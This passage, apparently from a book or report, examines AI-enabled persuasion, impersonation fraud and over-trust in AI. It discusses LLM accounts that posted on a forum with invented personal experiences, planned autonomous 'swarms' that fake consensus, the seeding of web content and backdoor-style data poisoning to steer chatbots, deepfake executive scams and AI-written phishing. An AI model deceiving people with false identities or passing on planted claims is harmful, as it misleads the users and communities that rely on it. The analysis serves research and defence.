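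After the moderators released the comments, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed them in *How Far Did They Go?*, using another LLM to label 1,532 comments by the tactics used to gain the reader's trust.

| Feature | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Refers to an outside source, such as a study or law | 74.8% |
| Claims personal experience | 64.7% |
| Refers to the identity of the reader or of a group | 46.1% |
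| Claims an identity, such as a profession or ethnicity | 42.9% |
| Claims formal qualifications or expertise | 3.9% |

An LLM has no personal experience, so every personal story the accounts told was false. They rarely claimed qualifications, perhaps because a life story is more convincing to strangers on a forum and harder to disprove. About 44% of the comments also used a vivid example as if it showed how common something was, which exploits the availability heuristic.

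Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the accounts relied far more on claims of authority than human members do, but their figures for humans come from earlier studies of the forum, not from the same discussions. Two people checked the labels for cognitive biases on 400 examples and mostly agreed with them. The researchers had used the same examples to improve the labelling, however, so its accuracy on the rest may be lower. They also could not compare the models, because the archive doesn't record which model wrote which comment.

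The Zurich experiment also cannot show that the invented identities worked. On the forum, people award a mark called a delta to a comment that has changed their view. The team's draft reported that its accounts earned deltas three to six times as often as human commenters, and that replies tailored to the reader did barely better than generic ones. Many human comments are hasty, so they are easy to beat. The forum's members had also asked for counter-arguments, and its rules require them to answer, so strangers get more attention there than in most places online.

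### Swarms and the limits of attention

In all these cases, people directed the work. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (published in *Science* in January 2026) of operations that AI agents would direct themselves. They define a "swarm" as a group of agents, each with a lasting identity and memory, that coordinate with one another, join real communities and adjust to what works. A swarm could try many versions of a message and pass on the successful ones within minutes. Its most important effect would be false consensus. People who heard the same view from apparently unconnected neighbours, parents and veterans would mistake it for independent agreement and might change their own view or stop voicing it.

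The 22 researchers who issued the warning propose that platforms continuously check for statistically unusual coordination, that services let people prove they are human without revealing who they are, and that an independent observatory collect evidence of AI influence. They also say the outcome is "not predetermined".

In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that a shortage of false material has never held back propagandists. There is already far more than anyone could read, most people see little of it, and those who see a lot usually went looking for it. Making more of it, or making it better, would therefore change little, because demand and attention limit propaganda. Discussing OpenAI's early cases, Nimmo similarly told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps with volume and translation but does not solve the problem of distribution.

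Russia's Internet Research Agency is the main test of online propaganda from before LLMs. During the 2016 American election it had 400 staff and at its height published almost 1,000 items a week, or about 2.5 per person, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Its material may have reached 126 million people on Facebook. An LLM could write a week's output in minutes. But Eady and colleagues (2023) found that 1% of Twitter users accounted for 70% of exposure to the agency's posts on that platform, and that exposure had no meaningful relationship with changes in people's attitudes or voting. Saving on wages would not have fixed the narrow exposure or the apparent lack of effect.

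A swarm is supposed to get around people's limited attention by going where they are already paying attention. The Reddit accounts had no followers, yet people read and answered them. An agent could also spend months discussing football or recipes before mentioning politics, and thousands of agents could do so at little cost. Limited attention hinders a swarm less than it hinders a flood of articles, but it is still an obstacle. A community's members have limited time for newcomers, and in Velez and colleagues' field experiment, eight weeks of covert argument from a chatbot that people used regularly had almost no effect.

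*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale, although the technology they need is improving and becoming easier to get. The Chinese-linked accounts that asked for help with automatic logins were a step in that direction, but people still managed them. Most of the experiments took place in wealthy countries, but the paper also considers places such as Mali, where competing groups spread information and few institutions can filter it, so fake consensus might meet less resistance. LLMs have been trained on much less text in many African languages, which may make propaganda in those languages clumsier but also make the software for detecting it less effective.

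The two sides are partly answering different questions. The sceptics' evidence is about political opinions, which more propaganda seems to change very little. Schroeder and colleagues also worry about what people believe their neighbours think, and AI-paraphrased messages did shift those beliefs in the experiment with 1,200 Americans. Nobody has yet measured whether such a shift lasts or changes what people do.

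### Planting claims for chatbots to repeat

A propagandist can also try to reach people through a chatbot they already use. The propagandist then does not need to attract readers, and the claims come from an assistant that many users trust.

Propagandists can get their material into a chatbot's answers in two ways. Companies train LLMs on text from the web, so a propagandist can publish a large amount of material and hope that a model learns from it. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so someone who publishes the only page on an obscure subject may see its contents in a reply within days. Researchers call a subject with few reliable pages a data void.

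The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources in dozens of languages. (It is separate from the Soviet newspaper.) The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites have few human visitors and are awkward to use, so the group suggested in 2025 that they were meant for machines, a tactic it named "LLM grooming".

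NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, tested the idea in March 2025. It took 15 false claims that the network had spread and put each to ten chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Of the 450 answers, 33% repeated the false claim, 48% rebutted it and 18% did neither. Seven of the chatbots cited articles from the network.

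Alyukov and colleagues (2025) reached a very different result in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* They put 13 questions to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 5% repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning that the claims were disputed or unverified. These references appeared mainly in answers about subjects that reliable media had hardly covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots were filling gaps in reliable coverage and showed little sign of successful grooming.

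Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to promote, and two-thirds of its prompts either assumed that the claim was true or asked for help in spreading it. This is a reasonable test of how badly chatbots can fail, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users see propaganda. Alyukov and colleagues' 5% is not a firm estimate of that either, because it amounts to about 21 answers to only 13 questions. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, also found in 2025 that a question's wording affects which sources chatbots cite. Across 300 questions about the war in Ukraine, chatbots cited, but did not necessarily endorse, sources attributed to the Russian state in about a tenth of answers to neutral questions and a quarter of answers to questions designed to draw out pro-Russian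 material.

Neither NewsGuard's test nor Alyukov and colleagues' can show what a model absorbed during training. A chatbot may repeat a false claim because it found the network's page in a search, because the claim also appeared elsewhere or because it accepted the question's premise. Work by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in 2025 suggests that planting something in training need not take millions of pages, since about 250 documents were enough to make models of very different sizes produce gibberish whenever they encountered a particular phrase. But no other text in the training data gave that phrase a conflicting meaning. A false claim about a well-reported war competes with thousands of accurate articles, while one about a minor official or a small town may have no competition.

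## Fraud: impersonating people with authority

A propagandist usually has to influence many people, but a fraudster may need only one employee to make one payment. A fraudster who poses as a superior can also give an order instead of having to convince the employee that something is true. The employee then mainly has to decide whether this person has the right to give the order, and may never ask whether it makes sense. That is usually reasonable, because managers often know things their staff don't and have to answer for the result, but it leaves the employee vulnerable to someone impersonating the manager.

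### Experiments on obedience

In 1961 the psychologist Stanley Milgram began testing how far people would go in hurting someone when ordered to. In the first version he published, 40 men came to a laboratory at Yale, supposedly to help with a study of memory. An experimenter told each of them to give another man, the "learner", an electric shock for every wrong answer, adding 15 volts each time. The learner was Milgram's accomplice and the shocks were fake. He sat in the next room, where he pounded on the wall at 300 volts and fell silent after 315. Whenever a participant hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". Twenty-six of the men (65%) continued to the last switch, at 450 volts.

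Milgram then varied the situation, with 40 participants in each of these versions:

| Version | Share who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room | 65% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Participant had to press the learner's hand onto a metal plate | 30% |
| Experimenter gave his orders by telephone | about 20% |
| Two other "teachers", both accomplices, refused to go on | 10% |

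Later researchers have questioned what Milgram's experiments show. Gina Perry, who studied his recordings and papers, found that the experimenter often went beyond his script and that many participants suspected the shocks were fake. Those who believed in the shocks were less likely to obey. Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that people continued because they believed in the scientific purpose. They point out that the experimenter's phrase most like a direct order was the least effective at getting people to continue.

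For ethical reasons, modern replications stop at 150 volts, roughly where the learner in most versions first demanded to leave. In Jerry Burger's 2009 replication, 70% of participants were willing to go further, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's equivalent version, and seeing one other person refuse made little difference. In a 2017 Polish study, 72 of 80 people went to 150 volts. Many people will therefore still follow such orders for a while, but the replications can't show how many would continue to the end.

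Orders by telephone worked badly for Milgram, but Charles Hofling and colleagues found in 1966 that they worked well on hospital nurses. A man the nurses had never met telephoned 22 of them during their shifts and said he was a doctor. He told each one to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten and said he would sign for it later. The label gave 10 mg as the maximum daily dose, the drug was not on the ward's approved list, and hospital rules forbade taking such orders by telephone. Twenty-one of the nurses set out to give the capsules, which were harmless, before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to 12 other nurses, ten said they would have refused.

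A fraudulent bank transfer resembles Hofling's experiment more than Milgram's. Giving medicine is part of a nurse's ordinary work, and Hofling's nurses heard no screams from the next room, as Milgram's participants did. An accounts clerk likewise makes transfers every day and sees no victim. Haslam and Reicher's explanation also fits fraud well, because an employee who wires money for a supposed secret takeover usually thinks she is helping her company.

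Robert Cialdini, who made authority one of his principles of influence, pointed out that people respond to its symbols, such as titles, uniforms and expensive cars, much as they do to real authority. Fraudsters usually add urgency, which leaves less time to check, and secrecy, which keeps away colleagues who might object. In the table above, such objections reduced obedience more than any other change. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) describes callers who use an urgent and aggressive tone, keep victims on the phone throughout, and urge them not to tell their family, their bank or the police.

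### The stages of an impersonation fraud

American prosecutors describe a typical sequence in an indictment they unsealed in November 2026, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). An employee, often in accounting, received an email that seemed to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential transaction. In a phone or video call that followed, the fraudsters allegedly used AI to imitate the executive's voice and sometimes face. The fake executive then referred the employee to a fake lawyer, supposedly from a major firm, who gave instructions for the payment. Prosecutors say three men and their accomplices approached thousands of companies in this way and stole about $129 million. No court has yet tried the charges.

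An attempt is worth making when

p × L > c,

where p is the chance of success, L is the amount the fraudster would get and c is the cost of trying. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and each costs $50, the target must be good for more than $50,000. If each costs 50 cents, a target worth $500 will do. AI can raise p, but it may matter more that it lowers c, because this makes smaller companies and ordinary families worth the trouble.

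A fraudster first gathers facts, such as who can approve payments, whose orders that person follows and what business is under way. Much of this is public, but reading it used to take hours for each target. In Heiding and colleagues' 2024 phishing experiment, discussed below, software built on LLMs researched the targets automatically, and its findings were accurate and useful for 88% of them.

To imitate a superior, fraudsters once needed a gifted mimic or enough of the person's emails to copy their style. Software can now copy a voice or writing style from samples, and listeners do little better than chance at telling the best voice clones from real voices. Fraudsters also need a pretext, a story that explains why the request is unusual and why nobody else may know about it. An LLM can fit the story to the target's industry and language, answer follow-up questions immediately, and do the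 same for many other targets.

AI helps least with collecting the money. Fraudsters still need bank accounts that will accept large transfers, and a way to move the funds before anyone freezes them. People also still do much of the acting. According to prosecutors, one of the three men played the British lawyers himself, using a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call".

### The Arup video call

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received an email about a "confidential transaction". It seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain (Gangcuangco, in *Deepfake video conference sees criminals escape with HK$200 million*). The employee was suspicious, but he put his doubts aside after a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues, and sent HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in 15 transfers (Fortune,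 2024).

Everyone else on the call was a deepfake. The fraudsters had made them from publicly available video and audio, according to a police account in Business Insider India, and the money went to five local bank accounts. The employee discovered the fraud about a week after the first contact, when they checked with head office. The company reported it on 29 January, and police had made no arrests by May. Police called it the first fraud of its kind in Hong Kong, according to SCMP, a newspaper in the city.

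The employee's suspicion did not protect him because the fraudsters staged a video call with his boss, which would ordinarily be a good way to check an odd email. The call was part of the same deception, so it provided no independent evidence. The colleagues on the call probably also helped persuade him. In Milgram's experiments, seeing others refuse made people stop, whereas everyone on this call seemed to accept the plan. The transfers averaged about HK$13 million each, and someone who has made several may find it harder to question the next one, just as Milgram's participants increased the shocks by 15 volts at a time.

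Better computer security might not have prevented the fraud. Arup told Construction Briefing that the fraudsters had not compromised any of its internal systems (*Arup employee falls victim to US$25 million deepfake video call scam*). An employee with the authority to pay made the payments.

### Impersonating American officials

In May 2025 the FBI warned that people were posing as senior American officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the targets were themselves current or former officials. After some friendly conversation, the impostor would send a link, supposedly to continue on another messaging service, and try to get into the target's account. An impostor who steals an account can message the owner's contacts under a name they trust. The FBI warned again in December because the campaign was continuing.

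In the summer of 2025 someone also impersonated Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, on the messaging app Signal. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, and left voicemails for at least two of them. American officials said the attempts failed and were not very sophisticated.

More recently, scammers have impersonated officials to deceive the public. SC Media's *FBI warns of scammers impersonating agency online* (2026) describes AI-generated videos in which senior FBI officials seem to direct people to the bureau's website for reporting internet crime. The site is actually a copy, and fraud victims who file a report there give the scammers information for deceiving them again. In October 2026, police said that scammers had cloned a sheriff's voice (Cole, 2026, *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*). The FBI issued a similar warning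 about candidates' voices before the midterm elections (Markovic, 2026, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*).

### How much of this fraud uses AI

The best official figures come from complaints to the FBI. The table compares all complaints in its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) with those that mention AI. The category closest to the Arup fraud is business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive, supplier or other business contact to redirect a payment.

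| Type of crime | All complaints | Complaints that mention AI | All losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 (0.5%) | $3.05 billion | $30 million (1.0%) |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 (0.8%) | $798 million | $7 million (0.9%) |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 (6.0%) | $8.65 billion | $632 million (7.3%) |
| All types | 1,008,597 | 22,364 (2.2%) | $20.9 billion | $893 million (4.3%) |

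These numbers do not measure how much fraud uses AI. The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it refers to AI at all, so the count includes complaints from people who only suspect that a voice was cloned, and may include some from people who invested in a fake AI company. It leaves out victims who never realised that AI was involved. The numbers also can't show a trend, because the 2025 report was the first to count these complaints separately, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*.

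Losses to government impersonation fraud nearly doubled, from $406 million in 2024 to $798 million in 2025. In its September alert, the FBI reported nearly 61,000 complaints and more than $1.6 billion in losses from January 2025 to July 2026. If the alert counts the same kinds of complaint as the 2025 figures, complaints rose from about 2,700 a month in 2025 to about 4,100 a month in the first seven months of 2026. But fewer than one in 100 complaints in 2025 mentioned AI, so either AI explains little of this growth or victims rarely noticed its use.

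The strength of the evidence that AI was used also varies from case to case. The Arup fraud is among the clearest, because both the police and the company confirmed the fake voices and images. The claim about the sheriff's voice comes from the police. In the $129 million case, prosecutors wrote of "super intelligence" but did not name the tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026).

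A large loss or a convincing impersonation is poor evidence that scammers used AI. In the mid-2010s a gang posed as the French defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, and asked wealthy people to secretly help pay ransoms. On video calls, one of them wore a silicone mask of Le Drian's face. They took more than €50 million without any AI. Written messages can also be enough. Scammers posed as a company's chairman on WhatsApp and persuaded the chief executive of a Singapore-based firm to send $36.3 million for a fake acquisition, according to IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (2026).

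### Experiments with AI-written phishing

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away information. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular person. Researchers can test it safely by sending volunteers a harmless link and counting clicks.

Automated tailoring of phishing messages is older than LLMs. In a test that Seymour and Tully reported in 2018, software chose promising targets on social media and wrote messages about topics from their posts. Between 30% and 66% of recipients clicked, nearly three times the rate for ordinary phishing, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026).

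In 2023, Fredrik Heiding and colleagues tested phishing emails written by GPT-4. Between 30% and 44% of recipients clicked, compared with 19% to 28% for ordinary phishing emails and 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote using a method based on known cognitive biases. In 2024, they tested newer models on 101 people in four groups. Fully automated emails got clicks from 54% of recipients, the same as emails written by human experts. The rate was 56% when a person could correct the AI's work and 12% for ordinary phishing emails.

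The often-quoted gap between 54% and 12% compares tailored emails with generic ones, so much of it may come from the tailoring. The fair test compares AI with the human experts, but with about 25 people in each group, each group's 54% has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. The experiment does show that the software could do a skilled person's job at least tolerably well, while taking up far less of people's time.

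Later results are mixed. In 2025 Heiding and Reuters journalists sent chatbot-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. The study couldn't show whether AI did better or worse than a person would have, because it didn't test human-written emails. The same year Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, reported that its AI's emails were 24% more effective than its human specialists', up from 31% less effective in 2023. These figures are relative, so if the specialists had fooled 4% of recipients, a 24% advantage would mean the AI fooled about 5%.

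*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) measured suspicion instead of clicks. One group rated 35 emails that LLMs had tailored using public social media posts, and another rated real phishing emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. The LLM emails seemed more realistic and less suspicious. But this comparison also can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of tailoring, and the group that saw the LLM emails knew slightly less about phishing. The differences among the 35 LLM emails are more informative. Emails aroused less suspicion when they had more personal detail (a correlation of −0.49) or a more credible sender (−0.44). Seven of the ten most suspicious emails were weakly personalised, compared with two of the ten least suspicious.

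None of these experiments tested whether an AI posing as someone's boss could persuade them to send money. Clicking a link takes a second and seems harmless, while a large transfer gives an employee more reason to hesitate. Click rates are therefore a better guide to how easily a fraud can begin than to how often it will succeed.

### Checks that do not depend on spotting the fake

Training people to recognise phishing made little difference in the largest recent test. In 2025, Grant Ho and colleagues reported on ten simulated phishing campaigns among more than 19,000 employees of a hospital system in San Diego. Trained employees fell for the simulated emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. A good voice clone is probably harder to spot than a phishing email.

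A company can instead require the same check for every payment to a new account or above a certain sum, no matter who seems to have asked for it or how genuine they sound. Employees can then check a request from the chief executive without having to suspect an impostor or risk offending the real chief executive.

The simplest check is to call the person back on a number from the company's own records. A number taken from a fraudulent message or caller would reach the fraudster. A web search can also lead to the fraudster, as the copies of the FBI's site show. Arup's employee discovered the fraud by contacting head office, and doing so a week earlier could have prevented it. Another option is to ask a question that only the real person could answer. In 2024 an executive at Ferrari received a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive. The executive asked which book the chief executive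 had recommended a few days before, and the caller hung up.

Requiring two approvals brings in a person whom the fraudster has not yet deceived, and makes it harder to keep the payment secret. Suppose each of two employees would approve 20% of fraudulent requests. If they judge independently, the share that gets past both is

0.20 × 0.20 = 4%.

If the second person trusts the first, it remains 20%. The second person therefore needs to check the request at its source rather than rely on a colleague's signature on a form.

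The obedience experiments offer some indirect support for involving other people. When Rank and Jacobson repeated Hofling's experiment in 1977 with a familiar drug and let the nurses talk to colleagues, only 2 of 18 were ready to give the overdose. But they changed two things at once, so knowing the drug may have mattered more than talking to colleagues. None of this evidence comes from a trial that randomly assigned companies to use call-backs or second approvals, so it can't show how much money these checks save.

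Hofling's experiment also shows the weakness of written rules. The hospital had already forbidden what the nurses did, but an authoritative voice was enough to make 21 of 22 ignore the rules. It is harder to talk an employee into bypassing a payment system that won't release money until a second person has confirmed the payment.

When these checks fail, a quick response matters. In 2025 the FBI tried to stop 3,900 fraudulent transfers worth $1.16 billion and helped freeze $679 million, or 58%. That rate covers only the cases in which the FBI stepped in, probably those that victims reported quickly, so it isn't a typical victim's chance of recovering money. In one of these cases, a city government in Oregon had sent more than $6 million to the account of another fraud victim, who had been told to pass money on. The receiving bank had frozen the account a month earlier because of another fraudulent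 payment, so it asked the sending bank to confirm the transfer instructions, and the sending bank recalled the money.

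## Over-trust: why people accept wrong answers from AI

AI can mislead people without anyone intending it to. A chatbot may give a wrong answer, and the harm then depends on whether the person who asked notices. People often miss the error, for reasons that each make some sense.

Checking takes effort, to begin with. If a check would always reveal a mistake, it is worth making only when

(1 − p) × L > k,

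where p is the chance that the answer is right, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer and k is the cost of checking. Suppose a mistake would cost $40. Checking a chatbot that is right 95% of the time is worth up to $2 of the user's time, but checking one that is right 99% of the time is worth only 40 cents. As a system becomes more reliable, people have less reason to check it, so its remaining errors are more likely to get through. People also tend to ask about things they don't know, which are the hardest for them to check.

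Fluent wording also makes people more likely to accept wrong answers. People who talk about something they do not understand often hesitate or misuse the vocabulary, so a person's fluency is some evidence of knowledge. Fluency is much weaker evidence in an LLM, which can produce a false sentence as smoothly as a true one.

Machines also seem neutral. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, reports interviews with voters who used chatbots as nonpartisan researchers in place of news coverage and campaign literature. A chatbot has no party or career, but the company that trains it and writes its instructions may have its own interests.

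People also watch a system less closely after it has worked well. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had students handle several flight tasks at once while an automatic system monitored the engines. Students noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. Students whose only task was to watch the engines missed very few failures, so the risk is greater when people are busy with other tasks.

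### Automation bias in a flight simulator

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the best-known early experiment on it in 1999. They had 80 students keep a simulated aircraft on course while watching a set of gauges. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

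When the aid failed to announce events, students who had it missed about 41% of them, while students without it missed about 3%. Missing a problem because the machine did not flag it is called an omission error. Students also made commission errors, which means they followed the machine's wrong advice. They did this about 65% of the time when the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted.

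The 3% figure shows that the monitoring was easy for people who knew they had to do it themselves. The 65% figure has no comparison group, because students without the aid had no advice to follow. It is still striking, because the students who had the aid also had the correct information on their screens. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually doesn't have the correct information in view, so finding an error takes more work.

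The students had little to lose by being wrong. In a later experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy. The next section covers how much this helps pilots and doctors, who have to answer for their accuracy every day.

### Cognitive surrender

The aid in the flight simulator could only announce an event and recommend a response. An LLM can work through a whole problem, so its user can hand over the reasoning as well as the monitoring. *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. The paper distinguishes this from using a tool such as a calculator to support one's own thinking.

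Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, used puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

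In the first experiment, some participants worked alone on seven puzzles and others had an optional chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and a confident wrong answer to others. People working alone solved about 46% of the puzzles, according to Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*. People with the chatbot solved 71% when it was right and about 31% when it was wrong.

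Participants consulted the chatbot on more than half of the puzzles. Once they had, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. The signal detection formulas from the section on perception can separate their judgement from their willingness to go along. Counting the rejection of wrong advice as a hit (20.2%) and the rejection of right advice as a false alarm (7.3%) gives

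d′ = −0.83 − (−1.45) = 0.62

c = −½ × (−0.83 − 1.45) = 1.14.

The participants therefore had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but leaned very strongly towards accepting whatever the chatbot told them.

Using the chatbot also made people more confident in their answers, even when its advice was wrong. People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its mistakes, as in Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories. People who enjoy thinking hard, and people who did well on tests of solving unfamiliar problems, were less likely to accept them.

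In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy overall, though correct answers from the chatbot made up some of the loss. Participants did worse when the chatbot was wrong, with or without the limit.

In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong advice, while the others rejected 20%. The incentives and feedback raised accuracy most when the chatbot was right, so participants had not simply become suspicious of everything it said. Because the same group got both the bonus and the feedback, we can't tell which mattered. The feedback may well have mattered more, since it let them see that the chatbot made mistakes. In ordinary life, people who act on a wrong answer may not find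 out it was wrong for weeks, if ever.

None of the three experiments compared the chatbot with a human adviser. They show that people often accept wrong advice from AI, but not that they accept it more readily than they would from a person who seemed to know the subject. Earlier research suggests they might, because people who can revise an estimate after hearing someone else's typically move only about a third of the way towards it. But estimating is a different task, and someone stuck on a logic puzzle has less reason to keep a first guess.

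### When deference pays

Accepting advice without much scrutiny isn't always a mistake. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that there are many cases in which "turning off thought can be a good thing". His own results make it possible to estimate when. If the AI is right on a share p of the questions, having access to it helps on average when

71p + 31(1 − p) > 46,

which means when p is more than 15 ÷ 40, or 37.5%. The chatbot added 25 points when it was right and took away 15 when it was wrong, so it could be wrong more often than right and still help. The threshold should be about the same for people who consult the chatbot more often, because the gain and the loss would grow together.

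The calculation assumes that people would go on trusting a chatbot that was usually wrong, and that every mistake costs the same. Suppose instead that the mistakes the AI causes are ten times as costly as the ones it prevents. It then has to be right on more than

(10 × 15) ÷ (25 + 10 × 15) ≈ 86%

of the questions to be worth using. Someone asking a chatbot about film trivia and someone asking about drug doses should therefore set very different standards.

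The average also doesn't show which subjects the errors fall on. If an assistant is right on 95% of questions, the same figures imply that its users would get about 69% right overall, compared with 46% on their own. If someone then arranged for all of the errors to concern one company or one candidate, the users' overall accuracy would still be 69%, but on that subject it would be 31%, and they would have no warning of this from using the assistant on other subjects. A company could do this through a chatbot's instructions, and an outsider could try it by publishing false pages on a subject that reliable sources have neglected.

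### Giving up "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave measured whether people's answers were right, not whether people chose to answer at all. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments on that choice with 3,132 participants. They asked participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline any of them. They chose details that are rarely written down, so that an LLM trained mostly on text would tend to invent an answer. The LLM they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

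In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the LLM declined 6%. The LLM had sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers they had saved in advance. This time the rate fell from 44% to 3%.

In the later experiments, participants in some groups gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering paid only if the chance of being right was above 50%. The table shows two of these experiments, one in which people could ask for advice and one in which it appeared automatically, as AI summaries do above search results.

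| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Advice on request, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatic advice, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatic advice, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Money made people with AI more careful. They asked for advice less often and got more answers right, but they still did much worse than people without AI. In the second row, people without AI got 27% right and 32% wrong, a loss of about 3 cents over six questions. People with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, a loss of about 36 cents.

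Across the groups with no money at stake, accuracy fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it, so some people must have given up a correct answer, or one they could have worked out, for a wrong one from the LLM. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. People without AI declined to answer 17% of the time, which probably lowered their average, but even if confidence was zero in all those cases, it would have averaged only about 36 in the rest.

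One objection to the study is that the researchers picked questions the AI would get wrong. People who have found chatbots reliable have good reason to prefer a chatbot's answer to "I don't know", and nothing warned participants that the AI would be less reliable about films. Marcoccia and colleagues defend the design by arguing that when advice is good, nobody can tell sensible delegation from careless deference. They did not test whether people also stop saying "I don't know" when the AI is usually right, and if people do, that may not be a problem. The accuracy figures also don't apply to the best chatbots. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered most of the questions correctly, although all three got one wrong, about the car a character drives in an Italian comedy.

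The experiments do show that people had little sense of when a question was beyond the AI's ability. The LLM gave them a single definite answer. A search engine might have shown them several pages that disagreed, or none that answered the question, and either would have given them a reason for doubt.

### Text that loses its doubts

Words like "probably" and the names of sources can sometimes help a reader judge a claim, but they are the first details lost when AI systems summarise one another's work. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news article about a plan to renovate libraries and told it to pass on the important parts. They gave the result to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and repeated this 100 times.

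The researchers tracked 26 details in the article, and on average 8.8 of them remained in the final version. The city's name always remained, but quotations, percentages and cautious wording disappeared within the first few steps. In the original, a councilman who opposed the plan argued that its budget was "likely to increase". A reader of the final version might learn of the plan and its cost but not that anyone had doubted the figure.

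Ghafouri and Ferrara also relayed ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very hesitant to absurdly confident. All ten ended up sounding moderately confident. This helps by toning down exaggerated claims, but it can also make a guess sound as certain as a well-established finding.

People then read either the original texts or versions that had gone through all 100 steps. They rated the relayed versions as more credible and more polished, but remembered fewer facts from them.

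Few real texts pass through 100 AI systems, but most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, and much of the cautious wording disappeared in the first one or two. The instruction to share only the important parts also encouraged cuts, and more might survive with a different model or instruction.

### Chatbots as election advisers in 2026

Voters in the American midterm elections of November 2026 had many reasons to ask a chatbot for help, because rules and deadlines differ between states and ballots can be long. Robert Siebelink, a Democrat in California, faced 61 candidates for governor alone. He uploaded his ballot to Claude, asked which candidates best matched his values, and finished in less than half an hour. "That's the most informed voting that I have ever done," he told The New York Times. Chris Johnson, a Republican in Georgia, asked ChatGPT for the most libertarian candidate. He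 said he felt "a bit lazy" afterwards and was not sure everything it told him was correct.

Estimates of how many people did this vary widely. In October, 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they were using chatbots for information about the elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). But in a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship, two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). Pew's question was narrower, covering only chatbots and this year's elections, while someone who had read an AI summary above ordinary search results could reasonably have said yes to the other survey.

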